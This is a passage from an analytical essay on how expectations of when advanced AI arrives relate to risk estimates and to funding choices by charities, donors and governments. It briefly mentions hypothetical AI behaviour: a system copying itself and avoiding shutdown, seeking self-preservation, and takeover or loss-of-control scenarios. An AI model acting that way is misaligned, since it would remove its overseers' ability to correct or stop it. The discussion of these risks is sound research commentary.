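The 2023 study by Rosenberg and colleagues, described earlier, is the clearest example of people agreeing on timing but not on risk. Both groups thought powerful AI would very probably exist by 2100, but their estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe by then differed more than a hundredfold. Their estimates for a wider set of harms over the next thousand years were much closer.

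Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap between the two groups' estimates for 2100. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Over the eight weeks, the concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20% and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants attributed changes in their estimates to something other than the arguments made during the project.

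The organisers also looked for questions about events before 2030 whose answers would bring the groups closer together. One of the best they found would, on average, close only about 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap. Questions about progress in many AI abilities, a common topic in debates about timelines, would do little to narrow it. The sceptics expected to respond more to demonstrations of dangerous behaviour, such as an AI copying itself and avoiding shutdown, while the concerned group cared more about progress in alignment research. Evidence only that AGI was closer would therefore probably do little to settle the dispute.

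The groups disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, whether killing everyone would remain hard even for an advanced AI, and how well society would respond to the danger.

The two groups also disagreed about how long AI would take to far surpass people in every relevant field. Some sceptics thought that many tasks would still need humans after AI could do most mental work, and that AI would need strong physical abilities to do severe harm. This dispute is about the timing of a later stage than the one people usually mean when they give a date for AGI. It helps explain why the groups' median dates for AI displacing humans as the main force in the world were 405 years apart.

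The two groups disagreed in these ways because they started from different assumptions. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned participants noted that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as large mammals did on most continents after humans appeared. They were also more willing to trust multi-step theoretical arguments. One reader replied that they had little choice but to rely on such arguments, because nothing like advanced AI has existed before and the historical record favours the sceptics.

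### Etzioni's survey and Russell's answer

In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni asked 193 fellows of a leading scientific society for AI when they thought superintelligence would arrive. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* lists the 80 replies. Nobody chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose "never". Etzioni argued that anything over 25 years away was beyond the foreseeable horizon, and concluded from the late dates that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity.

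Stuart Russell, a computer scientist well known for warning about AI, was one of the fellows who had answered "more than 25 years." In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Dafoe and Russell objected that the survey had not asked about danger. They asked whether people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change because those are more than 25 years away.

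Some survey data supported Dafoe and Russell. Bostrom had surveyed 100 of the most cited AI researchers, and more than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. More than half also thought it would take over 25 years for the chance of human-level AI to reach 50%. Two majorities of the same group must overlap, so at least some respondents expected human-level AI to arrive late and still saw a substantial danger. Bostrom thought the researchers had put too little probability on late dates.

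Etzioni replied that claims about risk should rest on data, which was the point of the survey, and that differences over the details remained. He also apologised for quoting a fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump.

Russell's objection seems right. "More than 25 years" covers both 26 years and 500, and in the earlier worked example a person with a median of 50 years has to rank AI first after about 21 years. But for the 20 fellows (a quarter) who answered "never", the answer about timing does settle the question, because the conditional risk can't arise if superintelligence never exists.

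The same confusion can occur within a single survey item. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in AI, mostly academics. Of these, 42% agreed that AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about", but 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least 19% must have agreed with both. The first statement combines a belief about timing with a judgement about what deserves worry, so responses to it can't show whether one leads to the other. Someone who disagrees with it may expect AGI next year, or may expect it in 2090 and think that is soon enough to worry about.

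### What else could produce the link

The simplest explanation for a link between expecting AGI sooner and rating its risk higher is that a shorter timeline leaves less time to prepare. But fear of AI could also lead people to expect AGI sooner, because frightened people may follow every new model closely and notice the successes more than the failures. Surveying each person once would produce the same correlation either way.

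Both beliefs could also come from a general sense of how badly things will go, a third factor proposed in *Against a general factor of doom* (Heninger, 2022). Heninger started from a survey of climate experts in which those who expected the worst damage were also the most opposed to geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, though one might expect them to be more open to it. Heninger guessed that people settle on an overall level of gloom and then answer each question to match. People worried about AI might do the same when asked how soon it will arrive, how hard it will be to make safe, and whether governments will cope.

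Several readers replied that some of these answers, including those about timing and risk, ought to be correlated anyway. So a link between those two is not good evidence of gloom by itself. Links between logically unrelated questions would be better evidence, and Heninger suggested testing whether people who are gloomy about AI are also gloomy about other fields.

In the 2022 tournament, people who gave high estimates for one threat tended to give high estimates for the others, which is some evidence of general pessimism. But general pessimism would not necessarily change AI's rank. If it doubles a person's estimates for AI, nuclear war and pandemics, AI's rank stays the same. Pessimists might therefore expect AI sooner and give higher risk estimates without ranking AI any higher than other people do.

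Heninger also made a quick, informal check of AI Impacts' 2022 survey data and found no apparent correlation between answers on extinction through loss of control and answers on the chance of human-level AI within ten years. The respondents were machine learning researchers in general, who may have thought about the subject less than people who work on AI safety.

Another possible third factor is what people have read. Field found that people who knew the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation, were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. The correlation was −0.23, about as weak as the one among the leaders. Safety researchers were also more likely than academics to think that existing methods could produce AGI, which usually implies an earlier date. Reading the safety literature might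 cause both beliefs, or people who already held them might have sought it out. The same uncertainty applies to the 2011 LessWrong analysis, which linked ties to the community with both earlier dates and greater worry.

Beliefs about timing could strongly affect how people rank AI even if expected dates and rankings are only weakly correlated. Some people might expect AGI later because they think it requires methods nobody has invented yet, and also fear it more because researchers can't practise making such a system safe. Their answers would partly cancel out those of people who find a late arrival reassuring.

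### Experiments on persuasion and timing

Experiments can separate these explanations by randomly assigning people different information. Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang did this in March 2024 with 2,440 American adults. Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and a control group got no date. According to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), the earlier dates generally did not make people more concerned about job losses. They also did not increase support for retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation. When the researchers combined the three forecast groups, they found that reading any forecast raised concern somewhat but did not change policy preferences.

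UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that only the 2060 forecast, on its own, raised worry about job loss by a statistically significant amount. The researchers suggested that a distant date may have seemed more believable than one two years away. The result doesn't show that later dates worry people more, because one group can reach statistical significance and another narrowly miss it even when their answers are similar.

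The experiment is also a weaker test of timelines than it first appears, because participants hardly changed their own views of when jobs would disappear. It mostly shows how people react to a date they don't adopt. People who came to believe that AI would replace most workers within two years might react quite differently. The experiment also concerned unemployment, which people may judge differently from a threat to their lives.

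Field tested reactions to catastrophic risk more directly. Each expert read one of four passages chosen at random, including Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of AGI arriving within a few years and a news article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Concern rose slightly across the sample, but no passage had a significant effect. Only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 per passage, so the experiment could have missed a small or moderate difference. The passages also differed in much more than what they said about timing.

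People's estimates can change after they hear a longer argument about AI risk. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people at a Harvard book event where Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argued that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. Among the 89 who answered both before and after, the median estimate of the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from about 50% to 70%. That exaggerates the change, because respondents chose from broad ranges and the median moved up by one. The average rose by six percentage points, and 54 of the 89 did not change their answer.

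Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it. The event had no control group, and people may have felt some pressure to agree after listening to an hour of discussion, even in an anonymous poll. It also did not vary the expected date of AI, so it can't show whether timing contributed to the change. A direct test would have to randomly shift when people expect AI, check that they believed the new dates, and then ask them about nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI.

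## How timing estimates enter decisions about priorities

Someone who ranks AI first among threats to human life may still have good reason to give their next donation to pandemic prevention, because priorities also depend on how much extra work would achieve, how long it would take and how much others are already doing. Beliefs about when advanced AI will arrive affect all three judgments, sometimes in opposite directions.

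### Arguments from timing

One argument is that people should deal with the nearest dangers first. A LessWrong commenter who supposed in 2011 that friendly AI was 50 years away reasoned that if other catastrophes could strike within 10 or 20 years, people might never get to build it. The strength of this argument depends on how likely the nearer catastrophes are. With the rival hazard from the earlier worked example, the chance of a catastrophe within 20 years is about 0.7%, which hardly lowers the expected value of work on AI. Someone who put the chance at 30% would have a much stronger reason to address the nearer dangers first.

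A more distant danger can need an earlier start. If a pandemic is 15 years off and preparing for it takes 5, the work can wait 10 years, whereas if AI is 50 years off and making it safe takes 45, the work can wait only 5. The same commenter accepted this and thought it sensible for a few people out of seven billion to start on AI at once. But nobody knows how long the work will take, and early researchers may prepare for the wrong kind of AI, such as game-playing agents instead of language models.

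Work on AI could also deserve priority because a safe AI would reduce the other risks. Another 2011 commenter described an extreme case in which other dangers will kill everyone in 2100 unless AI arrives first. A friendly AI would save everyone, an unfriendly one would kill everyone, and the friendly kind is no harder to build. Unfriendly AI would then not be a major threat, yet building a friendly AI would be the only way to survive. If friendly AI were harder to build, however, unfriendly AI would be a major threat, because careless developers would probably finish first.

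How much protection a safe AI would provide also depends on when it arrives. In the worked example, the rival threat carries a 2.5% risk by 2100. A safe AI that removed this threat on arrival would prevent about 2.2 percentage points of that risk if it came in 8 years, and 0.8 if it came in 50. Both figures are smaller than the illustrative 5% chance that the AI itself causes a catastrophe, so on these numbers the argument supports making AI safer but not building it sooner.

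Short timelines allow a different argument, one that doesn't depend on distant generations. The careers charity 80,000 Hours thinks that if AGI could arrive as soon as 2030, AI and biological risks would plausibly still be its top problems even if it cared only about people alive today. A 1% chance of extinction within ten years amounts to 80 million expected deaths, or 8 million a year. By the charity's count, illnesses that are cheap to prevent or manage kill around 10 million people a year in poorer countries, so the two problems would be similar in size. If the danger were 50 years away, many of its victims would be people not yet born.

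The usual reply is that problems of equal size may not be equally easy to reduce. Doctors already know how to prevent malaria, while nobody has shown how to make a machine safe if it is more capable than people.

### Ord on when to do the work

Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014) compares the reasons for working early with the reasons for waiting. The main reason to wait is what Ord calls nearsightedness. People can't see a distant threat clearly, so someone who spends ten years on AI safety may learn afterwards that another threat was more serious, that a different part of AI mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway.

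Some kinds of work benefit from an early start. Changing direction sooner wastes less effort, and people trained earlier can use their skills for longer. Money invested at a few percent a year buys about twice as much labour after two or three decades, and Ord thought an hour spent recruiting people to the cause could well produce a hundred hours of work later. Research may also have to happen in sequence, with one stage finished before the next begins. Ord was least certain about this reason for starting early, because examples from business suggest a head start of only a couple of years.

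Ord guessed that research on a particular risk done in 2014 could plausibly have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later. Investing the money for 25 years would also double it, so a donor who waited that long could achieve about twenty times as much. Ord therefore recommended spending the next decade mainly on choosing a direction, building skills and recruiting, and leaving most research on particular risks to the decades after that. He made exceptions, such as early research to find out whether a risk was credible or to interest other academics in it.

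This advice depends heavily on when human-level AI is expected. Ord used surveys in which experts' median dates were 2040 and 2050, which put most of the risk 25 to 35 years away. In February 2026, Metaculus users gave a median date of 2031 for AGI. If AGI arrives then, the decades Ord set aside for specific research shrink to seven years, from 2024 to 2031. By the same reasoning, a donor who expects AGI within a few years should fund research immediately rather than save.

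### Why the largest risk need not get the next dollar

Suppose, purely for illustration, that AI carries a 5% risk of catastrophe this century, pandemics carry a 1% risk, and a donor has $1 billion to spend. Spending the money on AI would cut the AI risk by 0.5% of its current level, or 5% × 0.005 = 0.025 percentage points. Spending it on pandemics would cut the pandemic risk by 5% of its current level, or 1% × 0.05 = 0.05 percentage points. The money would therefore reduce risk twice as much if spent on pandemics, even though the AI risk is five times as large.

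A gap like this can arise just because one field already has more money. According to *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world’s problems*, the charity measures how solvable a problem is by how much of it would be solved if resources doubled. Suppose doubling would solve 5% of either problem. If the pandemic field has $1 billion, another $1 billion doubles its funding and solves 5%. If the AI field has $10 billion, the same sum increases its funding by only a tenth and solves roughly 0.5%.

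The table shows how changes in tractability or timing affect the choice.

| Assumptions | Removed from AI risk (points) | Removed from pandemic risk (points) | Better use of $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.025 | 0.05 | Pandemics |
| Better methods let the money cut AI risk by 1.5% of itself | 0.075 | 0.05 | AI |
| Other donors fund the best pandemic work first, so the money cuts that risk by only 2% of itself | 0.025 | 0.02 | AI |
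| AI arrives sooner, which raises its risk to 25% | 0.125 | 0.05 | AI |
| The same, but only a third of the safety work finishes in time | 0.042 | 0.05 | Pandemics |

Reducing AI risk becomes the better use of the money if the donation can cut that risk by more than 1% in relative terms, or if the risk is above 10% and nothing else changes. The fivefold gap between the expert panel's slow and rapid scenarios suggests that a different view of timing could plausibly raise the estimated risk that much.

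But an early arrival also leaves less time for the money to have an effect. If the AI risk is 25%, at least 40% of the safety work has to finish in time for AI to remain the better choice. A shorter timeline can therefore move AI up a ranking of risks while making slow research on it a worse investment. Similar considerations may have influenced the AI safety leaders surveyed in February 2026, who leaned slightly towards fewer resources for misaligned AI despite their high estimates of risk.

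How neglected a problem looks also depends on how broadly people define it. In 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more* (2024), climate change gets about ten times as much money as biosecurity. 80,000 Hours' current list puts spending on preventing engineered pandemics at $1–2 billion a year, about a five-hundredth of what climate change gets. Most of the difference between these ratios must come from the second estimate counting a narrower set of activities.

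### How 80,000 Hours ranked the problems

80,000 Hours ranks problems by how much good an additional person could do, not by risk. AI has been first on its list since 2016. Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations* reports that the charity concluded at that time that AI was over a thousand times more promising to work on than health in developing countries, the lowest-rated area it had assessed.

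AI reached first place in 80,000 Hours' ranking of problems when AI researchers still estimated that high-level machine intelligence was 45 years away. According to its *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, the charity did expect that AI would probably be the most transformative technology "of our lifetimes", which is a loose belief about timing.

The table gives the main changes since then and the reasons 80,000 Hours stated.

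| Date | Change | Main reasons given | Was AI's timing a stated reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Climate change leaves the top group | It has far more money than other problems, and extreme warming looks less likely | No |
| October 2024 | Factory farming joins the top group | It causes vast suffering and gets little money | No |
| Spring 2025 | The charity concentrates its effort on AGI | AGI by 2030 is plausible, and laws and norms are not yet fixed | Yes |
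| June 2025 | People using AI to seize power enters near the top | AGI may come soon, and very few people work on the problem | Yes, in part |
| June 2025 | Nuclear weapons become part of great power conflict | The worst wars between great powers would involve them | No |

80,000 Hours' *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* calls AGI by 2030 plausible and "much sooner than most of us would have predicted five years ago". The charity already ranked AI first, but this new belief led it to put more of its effort into AI and largely stop producing new material on problems unrelated to AGI.

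According to 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025), the AI risk at the top of the list had mainly meant machines with goals that conflict with human interests. The charity now thinks an extra person might do more good by working on AI-enabled power grabs, because so few people do. It is unsure how likely or severe these would be, so the problem gained priority without anyone establishing that it is the larger risk.

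The 80,000 Hours list is weaker evidence about threats other than AI than it used to be. The organization no longer actively investigates problems unrelated to advanced AI, and warns that its views on them are unlikely to stay current. The list no longer ranks nuclear weapons separately. If the risk of nuclear war rose sharply for reasons unrelated to AI, the list might be slow to reflect it.

### What effective altruists want to fund

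Effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, have moved in the same direction as 80,000 Hours. *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, by Pedersen and Moss, reports answers from about 1,850 of them on how many resources different causes should get. AI was a top priority for 35%, global health and poverty for 30%, animal welfare for 21% and biosecurity for 15%. Biosecurity's average rating was nearly as high as the two leading causes' because another 47% called it a near-top priority.

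Global health and poverty had a clear lead in the first survey, in 2015. AI has risen steadily since then, and since 2022 only AI and animal welfare have gained. Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series Cause Prioritization* found that 42% of respondents had switched causes since joining the movement, and 54% of those (about 23% of all respondents) had moved towards the long-term future and catastrophic risks.

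Shorter timelines coincided with the later part of this rise, but the survey results don't show that they caused it, because respondents weren't asked when they expected advanced AI. AI was also gaining support between 2016 and 2022, when AI researchers' median predicted date hardly changed. General outlook seems to matter too, since people who were comfortable backing interventions with a low probability of a large effect, or who prioritized the very long-term future, tended to give AI a higher priority.

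One reader of the 2024 survey results asked why anyone would class AI as a cause for people who care about the distant future, when so many effective altruists expect the danger within ten years. One of the survey's authors replied that people who rated AI highly gave almost twice as large a share of resources to a category called "Longtermist (including global catastrophic risks)". This is hard to interpret because someone worried only about people alive today could reasonably choose a category with that label. The link between AI ratings and explicit concern for the long-term future is better evidence that the two go together. Many supporters of AI work apparently do care about future generations, even if short timelines mean they could support the work without that concern.

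### How Coefficient Giving spends its money

Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, is an example of how a change in expected dates can affect a budget. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, written in the second half of 2026, gives the figures.

| Grants | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety, security and building up the field | $168 million | $351 million | over $1 billion expected for the year |
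| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | over $150 million so far |
| AI figure divided by biosecurity figure | 5.6 | 5.4 | not comparable |

Timing is one stated reason for the increase. The head of this grantmaking reports that many experts now think transformative AI may arrive within a few years, and attributes their own shortened timeline to rapid technical progress, growth in AI companies' revenue and personal experience of using AI. The other main reason is that many new donors may be coming, and organisations need time to hire and plan before they can spend more money well. This resembles Ord's argument for early growth, but over about two years instead of two or three decades.

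The budgets for AI and pandemic prevention both roughly doubled between 2024 and 2025, and the ratio between them hardly changed. Coefficient Giving's total giving grew by just over half in 2025, so both fields received a larger share of it, and AI did not gain at the expense of pandemic prevention. Some of the biosecurity money is also a response to AI, since Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals Biosecurity* names viruses engineered with AI tools among the biggest possible threats.

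In spring 2026, Coefficient Giving said in a hiring notice that it expected to allocate about $1 billion that year to AI safety and catastrophic biological risks combined. A few months later, after committing $352 million in August, it expected to commit more than $1 billion to AI alone. It approved $160 million for a single new alignment organisation, its largest AI safety grant so far.

Coefficient Giving says that staff time is the main limit on its impact, so how it divides its money may partly depend on where it can find good projects and people to assess them. The amounts therefore do not show that it thinks AI is over five times as dangerous as pandemics. It has set up a team to plan for transformative AI arriving within a few years, while its other AI teams plan for a range of dates. It thinks most of its AI work would be worth doing even if transformative AI took much longer to arrive,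 so a later forecast might slow the spending without ending it.

### The 2023 statement

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

The statement does not rank the three threats or say when AI might become dangerous. Someone who expected advanced AI in 2090 and thought nuclear war the greater danger could have signed it without contradiction. The statement appeared a few months after ChatGPT and GPT-4, when many forecasters were moving their dates for advanced AI earlier, but it did not give timing as a reason.

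### National risk registers

Governments keep lists of emergencies to prepare for, and the period a list covers can determine whether AI appears on it. The UK Government published its *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) in July. *Why Horizon Scanning Matters*, by BCI, a professional body for people who plan for disruptions, counts 95 risks in it, up from 89 the year before. According to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), officials judge how likely each risk is to occur within the next two to five years and describe a reasonable worst case.

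AI affects this list mainly by making other dangers worse. Defence Online (2026) reports that seven new risks, including cyber threats, joined the register as AI made cyber attacks more sophisticated and more common. The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* (July 2025) separately lists AI itself among 26 slower problems, alongside climate change, antimicrobial resistance and an ageing population. The chapter on AI covers disinformation, lost jobs, cyber attacks and a possible arms race, and notes that people might use AI to design biological weapons. It gives no probabilities, on the grounds that traditional probabilistic assessments work less well for lasting problems that affect many systems at once.

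In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next national risk register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis answered that a separate AI risk register, kept by the science and technology department, already included them. Someone who read only the national register could therefore wrongly think that the government had ignored loss of control, the danger closest to unfriendly AI.

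The worked example shows how much the length of the period matters, at least for existential catastrophe. Over the next five years, someone with the fifty-year timeline would put the risk from AI at 0.04% and from the rival at 0.17%, so a five-year list should rank AI lower. Someone with the eight-year timeline would put AI at 1.1%. A short horizon is therefore a good reason to leave advanced AI off a list only if the people drawing it up expect such AI to come late. The British government does not rule out an early arrival. In March 2026 the technology minister, Kanishka Narayan, said it was preparing for the possibility of "very rapid progress with transformative impacts".

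Uncertainty about timing can also lead officials to assess a shorter period. The UK Government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* stopped at 2025 partly because AI was improving so quickly that its effects were hard to assess. The early cutoff made the assessment more reliable but left out the later years, when the largest dangers might occur.

The United States has looked further ahead, with a 2022 law that requires the Department of Homeland Security to assess global catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years. RAND (2024) carried out the assessment, which covered AI, nuclear war, severe pandemics, rapid climate change, asteroid and comet impacts, and supervolcanoes. The researchers expected the risk from asteroids and supervolcanoes to stay the same or fall over the next decade, and thought human activity was increasing the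 other four. Congress set the 30-year period for all the threats, so it does not reflect a particular AI timeline. On the fifty-year timeline, even 30 years is slightly too short for AI to lead, because its cumulative risk by then would be 0.7%, against 1% for the rival.

### Are the estimates good enough to guide spending?

Some critics think that forecasts of AI risk decades ahead are too weak to guide budgets. The disagreement between the two groups in Rosenberg and colleagues' study supports this view. If spending $1 billion cuts AI risk by 0.5% in relative terms, it removes 0.1 percentage points on the concerned group's estimate of 20%, but only 0.0006 points on the sceptics' estimate of 0.12%. Pandemic work removed 0.05 points in the earlier example, so a donor's choice between the two would depend entirely on which group they believed.

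The estimated effect of the money may be even less reliable than the estimated risk. Forecasters have given the size of the risk a lot of attention, but as Gan noted, nobody has measured what safety research achieves. Changing the estimated effect from 0.5% to 1.5% reversed the order in the earlier table, and it would be very hard to show which figure was right.

80,000 Hours argues that people who refuse to compare problems still choose between them, only with less thought. That is true, since a budget has to be spent on something, but the choice need not rest on a forecast of AI risk in 2100. A donor could prefer work that has already produced measurable results, or test plans against several scenarios without assigning them probabilities, as the British government does with its chronic risks. Scenarios can reveal that a plan is fragile, but they help much less in deciding how to divide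 $1 billion.

Donors can choose work that would be useful across a wide range of estimates. Better detection of new diseases, for example, would help whether or not AI was involved in creating them. Ord made a similar point about money, skills and political influence, which people can redirect if they picked the wrong threat. Returns also diminish as a field grows, so even donors who agree about the risks have a reason to divide a large budget between fields.

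Another objection is that surviving this century is worth less if the danger never ends. Suppose humanity faces a 1 in 6 risk of extinction in every century. On average it would survive five more centuries. Removing all the risk from the present century would raise that to six, a gain of only one century. The gain would be far larger if the danger were temporary, for instance because AI is risky when it arrives but later makes other threats easier to control. Anyone who prioritizes AI for the sake of the distant future therefore needs to forecast both when AI will arrive and what will happen afterwards. The argument based on people alive today does not depend on the second forecast.

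Organisations that act on short timelines may also be slow to change course if the timelines prove wrong. When the charity 80,000 Hours shifted its focus towards AGI, the commenter untanglerfish asked it to commit in advance to returning to its original focus if, for example, investment in AI fell below a stated sum or models had not met a stated benchmark by 2030. Another reader feared that the charity would lose credibility for years if AI progress levelled off before AI transformed the world. 80,000 Hours had said that it would look for signs that its plan was going wrong, but would need a fairly strong reason to change its overall approach. It did not specify what level of investment or performance would be a strong enough reason.
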